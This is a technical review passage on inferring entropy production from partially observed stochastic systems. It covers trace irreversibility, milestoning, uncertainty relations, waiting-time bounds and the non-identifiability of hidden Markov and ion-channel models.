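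Roldán and Parrondo tested the method on a simulated flashing ratchet, in which a particle hops among three positions in an uneven energy landscape that switches on and off at random. They recorded ten million steps, deleted the information about whether the landscape was on, and estimated the slope for blocks of up to nine positions. The slope kept rising as the blocks got longer, so they extrapolated it to infinitely long blocks. They also calculated the trace irreversibility directly from the known model, and it agreed well with the extrapolation. Both were far below the true dissipation, because deleting the landscape's state had removed evidence that better statistics on the positions could not restore.

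If an external force is just strong enough to stop the ratchet particle's average drift, pairs of positions are equally frequent in both orders, so D₂ is zero even though the particle still dissipates energy. The dissipation is detectable from blocks of three positions, but the trace irreversibility at this force is about a tenth of the real dissipation. Longer blocks also need much more data, since the reversal of a common block may never occur in a finite record.

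### Reversing the record correctly

The derivation assumed that a backward trajectory produces the backward trace. In Seifert's terms, time reversal and coarse-graining must commute, meaning that reversing the hidden trajectory and then recording it gives the same result as recording it and then reversing the record. Without this condition, the formula's result need not bound any physical quantity.

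State-lumping always meets the condition, because each state belongs to the same lump whether the process runs forward or backward. If the record lists jumps instead, reversal must turn a jump from i to j into a jump from j to i, and the instrument must be able to register both. If the record lists velocities, reversal must flip their signs. In *Fluctuating Entropy Production on the Coarse-Grained Level*, Degünther, van der Meer and Seifert (2023) informally compare the record to a movie and say that the observer has to know what it shows as well as play it backwards.

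Sometimes we don't know whether a variable should change sign under time reversal. Physicists often model a swimming microscopic particle with an equation in which an arrow gives the direction of its self-propulsion. Under time reversal, the arrow should flip if it represents a velocity but not if it represents a force. Seifert notes that the two choices give different values for entropy production, and that the equation alone doesn't determine which is right. Choosing between them requires a model of the chemistry that propels the particle.

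Milestoning, a common way of simplifying data, violates the condition. The analyst chooses some states as milestones, and the record shows the last milestone the system visited. For example, a ring of four states in which every jump, in either direction, has rate 1 is in equilibrium and has zero entropy production. States 1, 2 and 3 are milestones, and state 4, which lies between 3 and 1, is not.

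Suppose the system goes from state 1 through state 4 to state 3. The record shows 1 while the system is in state 4 and changes only when it reaches state 3. If the system makes the same journey backwards, the record shows 3 while it is in state 4. Reversing the first record gives 1 for that time instead, so the reversed record differs from what the instrument would have produced for the backward journey.

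This mismatch makes a reversible process look irreversible. When the record goes from 3 to 1 to 2, it shows 1 for an average of 0.83 units of time, because the final step is direct. When it goes from 2 to 1 to 3, it shows 1 for an average of 1.33, because that time includes crossing state 4. Reversing the record swaps these averages, so a viewer can tell whether it is running forward or backward. The formula for trace irreversibility, applied to the record with its waiting times, gives (4 − π)/8, or about 0.107 per unit time. This is not a lower bound on the true irreversibility, which is zero.

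The order of the milestones alone gives the right answer here. Changes between any two milestones are equally frequent in both directions, so the estimate made without waiting times is zero.

Blom, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Milestoning estimators of dissipation in systems observed at a coarse resolution*, found the same effect in a more realistic system, in which many particles hop on a ring and cannot pass one another. When the milestones were unevenly spaced, the waiting times differed between the two directions even without driving. This is called kinetic hysteresis. Dieball and Godec (2024), in *Perspective*, explain that it can arise whether the underlying motion is a jump process or a continuous diffusion. Schwarz, Hartich and Godec (2026), in *Milestoning Markov-jump dynamics*, show that its effect on the dissipation can persist even when the hidden motion is so fast that the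 record looks almost memoryless.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. Blom and colleagues argue that nobody can test for kinetic hysteresis without knowing the full dynamics, and that observers should therefore discard waiting-time contributions in the kinds of process they studied. They object to earlier work that called the absence of hysteresis a mild assumption. Seifert accepts the warning for milestoning, but keeps waiting times in records whose construction guarantees that hysteresis is absent, such as lists of observed jumps. The two positions are closer than they look, because an observer who knows how the instrument turns trajectories into records can check for hysteresis, while one who has only the record cannot and is safer using the order of events alone.

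Used in that way, milestoning can even improve a bound. Blom and colleagues considered eight particles driven in the same direction around a ring of nine sites, with an observer who tracks one particle. If the observer treats the tracked positions as a Markov chain, the estimate is one eighth of the true entropy production. Using only three evenly spaced positions as milestones raises the estimate to 71% of the true value. Because the milestones are far apart, where the particle goes next depends less on the direction it came from, so an analysis that ignores memory misses less of the entropy production.

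### The tightest bound for one hidden group

Trace irreversibility is computed from the whole trace, using almost no information about the hidden process. In *Tightest bound on hidden entropy production from partially observed dynamics*, Ehrich (2021) asked how much an observer gains by also knowing the number of hidden states. The main example is a four-state system that moves in discrete steps. The observer can identify states 1 and 2 but sees the other two as the same symbol, H.

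Ehrich first worked out which hidden chains fit the trace, using the probabilities of going from one visible state to another in a given number of steps while passing only through hidden states in between. With two visible and two hidden states, the probabilities for one, two and three steps generally determine the rest, but they leave two of the twelve free entries of the transition matrix undetermined. Ehrich varied these two entries over a fine grid, kept every combination that gave valid probabilities, and calculated the entropy production of each resulting chain.

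This amounts to mapping the identified set. The smallest entropy production in the set is the best possible lower bound given the trace and the assumption of two hidden states. In the example, and in 50 randomly generated four-state networks, the quantities came out in the same order:

true value ≥ smallest value in the set ≥ trace irreversibility ≥ apparent entropy production.

The differences can be large. In the four-state example, trace irreversibility was sometimes less than a tenth of the true value, and the new bound was much closer. At one setting with no net flow between the visible states, the apparent entropy production was zero while the other two bounds were positive.

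The search found no upper limit on entropy production. As the grid got finer, it kept finding chains with higher entropy production and exactly the same trace, because a hidden link that runs almost entirely one way can add a very large logarithm to the total without changing the trace. Even with perfect statistics and the right number of hidden states, the observer in this example could bound the dissipation only from below.

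Networks with a single cycle are an exception. Ehrich proved that their trace irreversibility equals the full entropy production, provided the cycle passes through the link between the two visible states. Such a network can also be recognized from the trace. For all journeys long enough to pass through H, the probability of going from 1 to 2 divided by the probability of going from 2 to 1 does not depend on the number of steps.

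The improvement on trace irreversibility depends on the assumed number of hidden states. An observer could try to infer this number by counting the exponentials needed to fit the journey probabilities, but Ehrich cautions that the data may be too poor for this and that a larger network could produce the same statistics. Allowing more hidden states cannot shrink the identified set or raise its minimum. Ehrich leaves open whether the minimum eventually falls to the trace irreversibility. If it does, the model-free bound is the best available to an observer who knows nothing about the size of the hidden network.

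### Entropy production of a single trace

The bounds so far concern averages over a long record, but Degünther and colleagues assign an entropy production to each individual trace. The trace must begin and end with what they call Markovian events, observations that fix the hidden state well enough to make the future independent of the past. One example is a visit to a state the observer can identify uniquely.

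If the events at both ends are of this kind, the entropy production of the trace in a steady state is

ΔS(Γ) = ln [p(Γ) / p(Γ*)].

Each hidden trajectory behind the trace has its own entropy production, Δs(γ) = ln [p(γ)/p(γ*)]. To connect the two, average e^(−Δs), which equals p(γ*)/p(γ), over all the hidden trajectories that produce Γ. The sum of the backward probabilities p(γ*) is p(Γ*), so the average is p(Γ*)/p(Γ), which is e^(−ΔS). Since the exponential function curves upwards, it follows that

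ΔS(Γ) ≤ average of Δs(γ) over the trajectories that produce Γ.

The value assigned to a trace is thus a lower bound on the average dissipation of the hidden trajectories that produce such traces. The hidden trajectory that occurred can dissipate less than this value.

When the end events are jumps, the formula needs a correction, because a jump turns into a different event under time reversal. In the six-state ring, a change of the display from A to B is a Markovian event, since it can only be a jump from state 2 to state 3. The next change is from B to C with probability 4/7. In the reverse direction, a change from C to B is followed by a change from B to A with probability 1/7. Changes from A to B and from B to C are equally frequent, so the correction for the ends leaves only the ratio of 4/7 to 1/7. The passage from A through B to C therefore has an entropy production of ln 4, or 1.386,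 which matches two net clockwise jumps at ln 2 each. A passage in the opposite direction has −1.386. Individual traces can have negative values, but the average cannot be negative.

Values for individual pieces of a record can help an observer find where and when a system dissipates. Degünther and colleagues use them to detect driving in parts of a network that the observer cannot see. For continuous motion, Das and Manikandan (2026), in *Localising entropy production along non-equilibrium trajectories*, instead train a neural network to find the force field that drives the system, using an inequality between currents and dissipation. They then add up the entropy production along each recorded path. They report that the inferred fluctuations remain statistically consistent with theory when some degrees of freedom are hidden. Their method assumes motion dominated by friction, such as that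 of a bead in water, and becomes exact only when the readings are very close together in time and include every relevant variable.

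## Stronger lower bounds from currents, ticks and waiting times

Estimating the trace irreversibility directly requires recording the rare reversals of long sequences, and few experiments run long enough to do this. Several methods therefore use statistics that are easier to measure, such as the variance of a current or the time between two visible jumps. The three-state ring has an entropy production of 0.693. The mean and variance of a single count give a lower bound of 0.667, and observing one link gives the full value.

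### The thermodynamic uncertainty relation

A current is a count that changes sign when the process runs backwards, such as the net number of clockwise jumps or the distance a motor has moved. Let J be its mean per unit time, and let its variance grow as 2Dt over a long time t. The thermodynamic uncertainty relation is

σ ≥ J²/D.

Barato and Seifert conjectured this bound in 2015, and Gingrich, Horowitz and colleagues proved it the following year. On the ring, the net number of clockwise jumps has mean 2 − 1 = 1 and variance 2 + 1 = 3 per unit time, so D is 1.5 and the bound is 0.667. Counting net crossings of a single link gives the same bound in the long run, with J = 1/3 and D = 1/6.

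The observer who knew only the enzyme's average output could not rule out near-zero entropy production without an extra assumption about the enzyme's speed. Measuring the variance makes that assumption unnecessary. The relation also holds for any number of hidden states, however unequal their rates.

It follows from a limit on how unlikely it is for every current in the network to run faster than usual by a small fraction ε for a long time. Suppose a link carries x jumps per unit time in one direction and y in the other, with x the larger. If the system spends its usual share of time in each state, the probability of this excess on the link decays exponentially at the rate ε²(x − y)²/[2(x + y)]. Because ln (x/y) is at least 2(x − y)/(x + y), this rate is at most ε²/4 times the link's entropy production, (x − y) ln (x/y). Summed over all links, the decay rate is therefore at most ε²σ/4.

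If every current were higher by the fraction ε, the observed current would be too. The variance of the observed current implies that the probability of such an excess decays at the rate ε²J²/(4D). This rate cannot exceed ε²σ/4, because speeding up every current is one way to produce the excess. J²/D is therefore at most σ.

For the ring, the only loss comes from replacing ln 2 with 2/3. The loss grows as the driving gets stronger. With rates of 10 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the bound is 14.7 and the true value is 20.7.

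The relation assumes a steady state and a hidden process that either jumps between discrete states or moves continuously with friction dominating inertia. Seifert notes that inertia can break the relation, and a pendulum clock is one example. A version for systems driven periodically at a frequency Ω replaces the current J with J − Ω dJ/dΩ, so the observer must also measure how the current changes with frequency.

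The relation also limits a molecular motor's efficiency. A motor that moves at mean speed v against a force f delivers power fv and dissipates k_BTσ, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Since σ is at least v²/D, the fraction of the consumed power that it delivers is

η ≤ 1 / [1 + v k_BT/(fD)].

The observer can measure everything on the right-hand side of the formula without counting fuel molecules. Suppose a motor takes steps of 8 nanometres against a force of 4 piconewtons, and the variance of its number of steps is half the mean. At room temperature its efficiency is then at most 66%. Seifert describes an application of the formula to measurements of kinesin, but adds that the uncertainty relation is quite loose in some theoretical models of motors.

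Manikandan and colleagues applied a short-time version of the relation to recordings of flickering cell membranes. According to Seifert, they obtained a lower bound of about 0.01 k_B per second for a patch of 4 square micrometres. Splitting one ATP molecule in a cell produces roughly 20 k_B of entropy, so the bound is equivalent to splitting about one molecule every half-hour. Little can be inferred from it about the cell's energy use, but any positive value rules out purely thermal flicker.

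Other bounds for continuous motion use correlations over time. For example, *CYNAR* (2026) derives a lower bound from a subset of a system's coordinates, assuming that the noise strength does not depend on the system's position.

### Regular ticks

Some hidden processes produce only a series of identical events, such as the spikes of a neuron. The number of events is the same whether the process runs forwards or backwards, so it is not a current and the uncertainty relation does not apply. *Thermodynamic cost for precision of general counting observables* (Pietzonka and Coghi, 2023) derives a bound from the regularity of such events, which it calls ticks. The measure of regularity is the Fano factor F, the variance of the number of ticks over a long time divided by the mean. F is 1 for ticks that occur independently at random and 0 for perfectly regular ticks.

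Suppose a tick occurs whenever the system crosses a certain link in either direction, and let σ̄ be the entropy production per tick. The bound is

F ≥ minₓ [1 − x² + x⁴ / (σ̄/2 − x artanh x + x²)].

Here x is the difference between the numbers of crossings in the two directions, divided by their total. When crossings are equally common in both directions, x is zero, and a run of extra back-and-forth crossings can occur without anything unusual happening elsewhere in the network. The number of ticks therefore varies at least as much as it would for independent events.

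A larger x reduces this noise, which is the 1 − x² term in the formula. But crossings mostly in one direction require a net current around a cycle, and the last term is the noise in that current. By the same argument as for the uncertainty relation, the current's noise can be small only if the rest of the cycle produces a lot of entropy. The minimum over x is the best compromise between the two kinds of noise for a given σ̄.

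The bound on entropy production is zero if F is 1 or more. If only crossings in one direction produce ticks, a similar formula applies, with a threshold of 1/2. An equilibrium system with two states can reach this threshold because it has to jump back before it can tick again. The time between ticks is therefore the sum of two random waits, which is more regular than a single wait.

With this method, an observer who sees only the ticks cannot exclude equilibrium for the ring. F is 1.10 if every crossing of one link produces a tick and 0.62 if only clockwise crossings do, and both values are above their thresholds.

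The method works best for systems that keep good time. As F gets small, the minimum entropy production per tick approaches 2/F. A clock with F = 0.001, which typically runs for a thousand ticks before it is off by one, must produce at least about 2,000 k_B of entropy per tick. Pietzonka and Coghi note that classical or quantum clocks based on coherent oscillations can break the bound.

They also applied it to published recordings of rat cortical neurons. The experimenters had stimulated the neurons with randomly timed pulses, so the regularity of the spikes could not have come from the input. With both excitatory and inhibitory pulses, the average Fano factor was 0.34, which implies at least 8 k_B per spike. With excitatory pulses alone, it was 0.23, which implies at least 12 k_B. A separate bound based on the variance of the gaps between spikes gave about the same results.

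These figures show that an active process controls the timing. However, they correspond to on the order of 10⁻²⁰ joules per spike, while estimates of actual energy use are around 10⁻¹¹ joules. Pietzonka and Coghi conclude that neurons use most of this energy to produce the spikes rather than to time them precisely.

### Waiting times between visible transitions

An observer who can tell which jump occurred and in which direction can learn much more from a few visible jumps than from a series of identical ticks. Van der Meer, Ertel and Seifert (*Thermodynamic inference in partially accessible Markov networks*) and Harunari, Dutta, Polettini and Roldán independently developed this idea in 2022.

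Let ν(I) be the rate at which a visible transition I occurs, and let I* be the same transition in reverse. The waiting-time distribution ψ(J, t | I) is the probability density that, after I, the next visible transition is J and occurs after a time t. The bound is

σ ≥ Σ ν(I) ∫ ψ(J, t | I) ln [ψ(J, t | I) / ψ(I*, t | J*)] dt,

with the sum over all pairs of visible transitions. It requires a steady state, and the observer must be able to see both directions of each visible link.

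The method avoids long sequences because each visible transition fixes the hidden state and is therefore a Markovian event. These transitions split the record into independent pieces, whose statistics contain all the information in the record.

Suppose the only visible link in the ring is the one between states 1 and 2. After a clockwise crossing, the system is in state 2. The next crossing is also clockwise if the system gets three jumps ahead, through state 3 and state 1 and back to state 2, before it falls one jump behind. Each jump is clockwise with probability 2/3, so the chance of this is

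(1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/16) = 8/15.

The same calculation gives a probability of 1/15 that a counter-clockwise crossing follows another counter-clockwise one. A clockwise crossing followed by a counter-clockwise one looks the same in reverse, as does the opposite pair, so mixed pairs contribute nothing. Pairs of clockwise crossings occur 16/45 times per unit time and pairs of counter-clockwise crossings 1/45 times. The difference is 1/3, the net current, and the bound is

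(1/3) ln [(8/15) / (1/15)] = (1/3) ln 8 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

Observing one link is enough to find the full entropy production. Between two successive clockwise crossings of that link, the system always makes three more clockwise jumps than counter-clockwise ones, however much it moves back and forth, counting the second crossing but not the first. The path is therefore 2³ = 8 times as likely as its reversal. This ratio is the same for every waiting time, so only the order of the crossings is needed. *An estimator of entropy production for partially accessible Markov networks* explains that the same holds for any network with a single cycle, where the logarithm of the ratio is the cycle's affinity.

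If several cycles share the visible link, quick returns may tend to follow one cycle and slow returns another. The ratio can then depend on the waiting time, and using both the times and the order can give a tighter bound than using the order alone. Seifert reports that the result is exact if the observer sees at least one link from each fundamental cycle. The fundamental cycles are a set of independent cycles from which all the others can be built.

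In a December 2025 review, Seifert listed the unproved conjecture that the waiting-time bound is always at least as good as the uncertainty relation. A month later, Gu (2026), in *Counterexamples to the conjectured ordering*, constructed a network for which the waiting-time bound is worse. Both bounds remain valid, so an observer who has the data for both can use the larger one.

The waiting-time bound can fail if the instrument registers several different jumps as the same event, because the event then no longer identifies the hidden state and the pieces of the record are no longer independent. Ertel and Seifert showed that the formula can then exceed the true entropy production, and they derived a different estimator for this case. *Waiting-time based entropy estimators in continuous space without Markovian events* (Fritz and Seifert, 2026) derives a bound for a particle that an observer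 sees moving between regions of space. This bound uses the times of the moves and doesn't require a move to identify the particle's exact state, but it is looser than a bound from more detailed observations.

Under strong driving, the reverse transitions may never occur in a finite record. With clockwise and counter-clockwise rates of 100 and 1, pairs of clockwise crossings would be a hundred million times as common as pairs of counter-clockwise ones. *Excursion-Resolved Thermodynamic Inference without Observing Reverse Transitions* (2026) addresses this problem.

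One visible link is also no longer enough for a ring whose rates vary periodically. *Inference of entropy production for periodically driven systems* (Harunari, Fiore and Barato, 2024) studied a three-state molecular pump with one visible link, using a method that requires a second experiment with the driving reversed. The estimate was below the true entropy production in every simulation, but the inequality proved in the paper includes a correction that weakens the guaranteed bound. When the driving produced no net current around the ring, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero even though the pump was dissipating energy.

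### The least dissipative model that fits

The numerical search that Skinner and Dunkel introduced in 2021 looks for the minimum

σ_min = min { σ(M) : M reproduces p(I), ν(I→J) and ν(I→J→K) }.

Here p(I) is the fraction of time that the display shows I, ν(I→J) is the rate at which it changes from I to J, and ν(I→J→K) is the rate at which it changes from I to J and then to K. The true process is one of the candidates, so the minimum cannot exceed the true entropy production. The observer who combined the enzyme's average output with a limit on its speed solved a small version of this problem and got 0.201.

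With only p(I) and ν(I→J), the minimum entropy production is the apparent entropy production, 0.347 for the six-state ring. A three-state Markov chain with this entropy production fits those data. In such a chain, however, the probability that the next change from B leads to C does not depend on whether the display came to B from A or from C. On the real display, this probability is 4/7 if it came from A and 6/7 if it came from C.

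Adding ν(I→J→K) therefore rules out the three-state chain. An inequality that Ertel and Seifert derived for indistinguishable transitions implies that any model matching the new data has an entropy production of at least 0.520. The minimum therefore lies between 0.520 and 0.693.

Kapustin, Ghosal and Bisker (2022), in *Utilizing time-series measurements for entropy production estimation in partially observed systems*, mention related searches that instead match waiting-time distributions, or both kinds of data.

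If a search stops before it finds the true minimum, or considers too few hidden states, the result is too high and may exceed the real entropy production, so it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. When an inequality discards information, the result is too low but still a valid lower bound.

### The dispute over waiting times

Waiting times are most valuable when there is no net current to observe. For example, a force can hold a molecular motor in place on average while the motor continues to consume fuel. Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, proposed a way to detect this hidden dissipation. They split the irreversibility of a record of states into a term for the order of the states and a term for the waiting times:

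σ_wait = (1/τ) Σ P(i→j→k) D(ψ(t | j→k) ‖ ψ(t | j→i)).

Here τ is the average time spent in a state per visit, P(i→j→k) is the probability of that sequence, and ψ(t | j→k) is the distribution of the time spent in j before a jump to k. When the record is played backwards, a wait in j that preceded a jump to k precedes a jump to i instead. If the waits before these two jumps have different distributions, they show which way the record is running.

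Martínez and colleagues applied the method to a four-state network in which the observer could identify two states but could not tell the other two apart. They extended the formula for this network so that the waiting times could also depend on the previous state. At the force that stopped the current between the two visible states, the waiting times gave a positive bound, while two earlier estimators based on that current gave zero. Kapustin and colleagues later simulated a similar network, recording about ten million states, and found that waiting times improved the bound. They also found that, near the stopping force, an estimator based only on the order of states gave spurious positive values because it was biased for finite data.

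Hartich and Godec (2021), in *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"*, responded with an example of a motor in equilibrium that steps along two axes, x and y. A step along y takes one jump, but a step along x goes through an intermediate state in which the observer cannot detect the motor. Until the motor reappears, the record still shows its last known position, as in milestoning. Forward and backward steps along both axes are equally likely, but the average wait is 0.625 units of time before an x step and 0.375 before a y step.

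The formula counts this difference as dissipation, although the motor dissipates nothing. Hartich and Godec calculate a waiting-time term of 1.5 per unit time. Their calculation appears to omit a factor of 1/4 from the step probabilities, and including it gives about 0.38. Either value contradicts the claim that the formula gives a lower bound on entropy production for every record of this kind.

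In *Reply to*, Bisker, Martínez and colleagues (2024) called the comment "essentially correct". They maintained that their formula is an exact expression for the relative entropy between the record and its reversal. The mistake was to assume that this relative entropy is always a lower bound on physical entropy production, which is guaranteed only if time reversal and coarse-graining commute. Their original analysis had implicitly assumed that the record at each moment depends only on the hidden state at that moment, which is not true of the motor's record.

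Bisker and colleagues also narrowed the claim in their title. Waiting times cannot reveal dissipation without a current if the coarse-graining is consistent and the next state and the waiting time depend only on the present observed state. They can if the previous state also matters, as in the four-state network.

The bound of van der Meer, Ertel and Seifert avoids the problem because it uses the waiting times between visible jumps. Reversing the record reverses each jump and the order of the jumps, but leaves the time between consecutive jumps unchanged. The instrument would record exactly this if the hidden trajectory ran backwards. So a difference in waiting times that would suggest irreversibility in an ordinary record of states can occur in equilibrium without contributing to this bound.

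The mathematical question is now largely settled. In *Perspective*, Dieball and Godec agree that waiting times can contribute to a valid bound when the observed value depends only on the current hidden state. They add that detectors with blind spots or minimum signal levels can produce records like the motor's without the experimenter intending it, and that the uncertainty relation is not guaranteed to hold for such records either. Like Blom and colleagues, they advise experimenters who know nothing more about the system to ignore waiting times. They also recommend sequences long enough to capture all the memory in the order of states.

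Schwarz, Kolomeisky and Godec (2024), in *Consistent Time Reversal and Reliable and Accurate Inference*, show why the length of the sequences matters. To allow for a memory of k states, their estimator divides Roldán and Parrondo's slope, Dₖ₊₁ − Dₖ, by the average time per state. In one example, it recovered 3% of the true entropy production for k = 1, 21% for k = 2 and 39% for k = 3, then stayed close to 40% as k increased. In another, it exceeded the true value at an intermediate k before settling. Schwarz and colleagues proved that the estimator gives a lower bound once k covers the full memory of the record, assuming that coarse-graining and time reversal commute. For smaller k, even an estimate that ignores waiting times can be too high.

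## The view that outputs leave the mechanism open

A lower bound on entropy production applies to every hidden process that could have produced the record. There are often infinitely many such processes, and some work in very different ways. If the probability of each possible record is the same under all of them, no amount of data can tell them apart.

### Redundant states

The easiest way to build a second mechanism with the same outputs is to add redundant states. For example, we can replace the high state of the two-state machine with two copies, each of which emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and moves to the low state with probability 0.1. The outputs stay the same however the machine divides its time between the copies.

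Computer scientists call such states bisimilar. They emit each symbol with the same probability and have the same total probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Zubia and Jansen describe a standard way to find them. It first groups states with the same emission probabilities, then repeatedly splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving to another group, until no group needs splitting.

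Some redundant states survive this procedure. Weiss and Nadler (2018), in *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States*, study HMMs with exactly two states that have the same emission probabilities. Even if these two states lead to different futures, a smaller machine can replace the original if the original starts in its steady state and its past outputs never give any evidence about which of the two states it is in.

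An observer can avoid redundancy by choosing the smallest machine that fits the observations. This is only a convention, since real systems often contain duplicate parts. It also does not guarantee a unique answer, because several machines of the smallest size may fit.

### Three channels with the same record

An ion channel is a protein in a cell membrane that opens and closes a pore for charged atoms. Experimenters can measure the current through a single channel, which shows when the pore is open but not which of several shapes the protein has taken.

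Suppose the three-state ring is an ion channel that is open in state 3 and closed in states 1 and 2. The table compares its rates with those of two other rings.

| Jump | Original | First rival | Second rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 → 3 (opens) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 → 1 (closes) | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 → 2 (closes) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 → 3 (opens) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

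All three rings produce open and closed times with exactly the same statistics, but the second rival can open only from state 2, while the other two can open from either closed state.

The rings match because the record determines only four numbers, which leaves two of a ring's six rates free. With only one open state, the channel starts afresh each time it opens, so the lengths of successive open and closed periods are independent. The open times are exponentially distributed with rate 3. The closed times follow a combination of two exponentials, with rates of 1.59 and 4.41 and weights of 1.09 and −0.09. The weights add up to one, so the four numbers are the three rates and one of the weights.

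Siekmann (2025), in *Modelling ion channels with a view towards identifiability*, derives formulas for the whole family of equivalent rings. In this example, the formulas allow opening rates from 1.59 to 4.41 for state 2 and from 0 to 1.33 for state 1. Each combination of these two rates determines the other four and gives the same record.

For example, being in state 2 of the original ring leads to the same future record as choosing between states 1 and 2 of the first rival with a fair coin. The original opens from state 2 at rate 2, the average of the rival's opening rates, 1 and 3. The rival also closes into state 2 half as often as the original, which compensates for the different role of state 2.

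The record still shows that the channel is out of equilibrium, because one of the two weights in the closed-time distribution is negative, which cannot happen under detailed balance. Every ring in the family is therefore driven, although the rings dissipate energy at different rates.

### The condition for equivalence

Blackwell and Koopmans asked in 1957 when two hidden chains produce the same outputs. According to *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*, the problem remained unsolved for almost 40 years. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi used linear algebra to solve it in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom* (1992) for chains in which each hidden state always produces the same symbol. Hayashi's *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (2018) restates their condition in a form that also covers noisy outputs.

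For each symbol s, let Wₛ be the table of probabilities that the machine emits s and moves from one given hidden state to another. If p lists the starting probabilities, the probability of the string 01 is the sum of the entries of W₁W₀p. Now take any invertible matrix T whose columns each add up to one, and define a second machine by

W′ₛ = T Wₛ T⁻¹ and p′ = T p.

For the string 01, the second machine gives

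W′₁W′₀p′ = T W₁ T⁻¹ T W₀ T⁻¹ T p = T W₁W₀p.

The inner factors of T cancel, and the remaining one does not change the sum of the entries. This holds for strings of any length, so the two machines have the same output probabilities. T can have negative entries as long as the new tables and starting probabilities do not. If T only reorders the states, the second machine is a relabelling of the first. Otherwise it can be a different mechanism.

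Ito and colleagues proved that two machines have the same outputs if and only if a matrix like T connects their descriptions, after removing the parts of each that the machine never reaches or that never affect the outputs. Hayashi adds that comparing the probabilities of strings up to a certain finite length is enough to check this.

The spectral algorithm of Hsu and colleagues relies on the same cancellation. Different choices of the algorithm's coordinates can correspond to different mechanisms, so correct predictions do not determine the mechanism.

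For HMMs in which two states have the same output distribution, Weiss and Nadler geometrically describe the set of models that are equivalent. We can plot each of the two states as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of moving from it to the other states. The outputs determine the line through the two points but not where on the line the points lie. As the points move along the line, the probabilities of entering each of the two states change so that the distribution of outputs stays the same.

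The points can move apart until a probability of leaving the pair reaches zero. They can move together until some outside state enters the pair only through one of its members. Transitions within the pair can restrict them further. The allowed positions form a connected two-dimensional region, in which each pair of positions represents one equivalent machine. In the ring, the positions are the opening rates of the two closed states, and the allowed region is a rectangle, with one rate between 0 and 1.33 and the other between 1.59 and 4.41.

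The outputs can still reveal that a pair of lookalike states exists. If every hidden state has its own emission distribution, the two-step probabilities of moving between emission types follow from the one-step probabilities. A lookalike pair can break this rule, because the machine's recent past carries information about which member of the pair it is in. In one of Weiss and Nadler's simulations, 1,000 outputs were enough to detect the pair almost every time.

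### How many rates an ion-channel record determines

Having only four numbers to determine six rates is an example of a general limit. For a channel with n_O open states and n_C closed states, the record determines at most 2n_On_C independent numbers. Ball (2011), in *Identifiability of Aggregated Markov Models of Single Ion Channels*, credits this limit to a 1985 paper by Fredkin and colleagues.

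They showed that, apart from degenerate cases, the joint distributions of two successive periods determine those of all longer sequences. We therefore only need to count the parameters in two distributions, one for an open period followed by a closed one and the other for the reverse order:

- The decay rates contribute n_O + n_C numbers.
- The weights in the first distribution form a table of n_On_C entries that must add up to one, so they contribute n_On_C − 1.
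- The second distribution has a similar table, but its row and column totals follow from the first distribution, which leaves (n_O − 1)(n_C − 1).

These add up to 2n_On_C. The table compares this limit with the number of rates in a model where every pair of states is connected.

| Open states | Closed states | Rates in the full model | Most that the record can determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
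| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 90 | 42 |

The limit also explains Blackwell and Koopmans's eight strings. Gilbert (1959), in a follow-up to their paper, considered a display that merges N hidden states into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. The outputs determine at most N² − Σn² parameters and leave Σn² − N undetermined. For four states in two groups of two, they determine at most 8 parameters and leave 4 undetermined. With only two groups, the first expression equals 2n_On_C.

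The limit can be lower if few routes connect the open and closed states. Fredkin and Rice showed in 1986 that it is 2R(n_O + n_C − R), where R is the smaller of the ranks of the tables of opening rates and closing rates. Ball gives an example with two open states, two closed states and eight rates. The simple limit of eight would allow the record to determine all the rates, but R is 1, so the record determines at most six.

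Kienker proved in 1989 that, again apart from degenerate cases, two such channel models are equivalent exactly when one can be converted into the other by an invertible matrix that mixes open states only with open states and closed only with closed. This is the ion-channel version of the condition that Ito and colleagues later found.

### Different wiring with the same number of rates

A model within the limit can still produce the same outputs as a model with different connections. Suppose a channel has two closed states that are not connected to each other. It opens from the first at rate 1 and from the second at rate 4, and it closes into each at rate 1. Siekmann gives formulas for converting any such model into a chain in which the channel can open only from the second closed state. In the equivalent chain, the channel moves from the first closed state to the second at rate 1.6 and back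 at rate 0.9. It opens from the second at rate 2.5 and closes at rate 2.

Both models satisfy detailed balance and have four rates, the most that a record can determine for one open and two closed states. The record determines all four rates within each wiring, up to relabelling, but cannot be used to distinguish the two wirings. To a biologist, the first model suggests two independent sites where a signalling molecule, or ligand, can bind and open the channel, while the chain suggests two binding steps in sequence.

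Changing the ligand's concentration can help distinguish the two models. If the first model is right and both opening rates are proportional to concentration, doubling the concentration raises them to 2 and 8. The equivalent chain then needs a backward rate of 1.8 between the closed states instead of 0.9. But if the backward step is a ligand molecule coming off the protein, its rate should not depend on the concentration. The observer can therefore reject the chain, but only by using chemical knowledge as well as the two records.

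Siekmann concludes that recordings at constant ligand concentrations are unlikely on their own to reveal how the channel protein changes shape. He recommends building models from more direct evidence, such as the channel's response to rapid changes in concentration. The number of candidate models grows very quickly with the number of states, from 38 ways to connect four open and closed states to about 10.7 billion for ten.

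Some large models are unambiguous. Ball describes eight ten-state wirings for the glycine receptor, a channel in nerve cells. Ball and colleagues showed that, with few exceptions, one can distinguish these wirings and determine their rates from the record. The result covers only wirings that biologists had reasons to propose, all with far fewer connections than the full model.

### Generators and predictors

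An observer who cannot recover the mechanism can still look for the best predictor of its outputs, though this predictor can be much larger than the mechanism.

For example, an observer needs the belief state to predict the two-state machine's next symbol. If the machine starts from the steady state, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.644 after a single 1, 0.701 after two and 0.717 after three. Each longer run of 1s gives a new value, so the best predictor of this machine needs infinitely many states.

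The best predictor can also store more information. For a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.51, the best predictor has to store the last symbol, which takes one bit.

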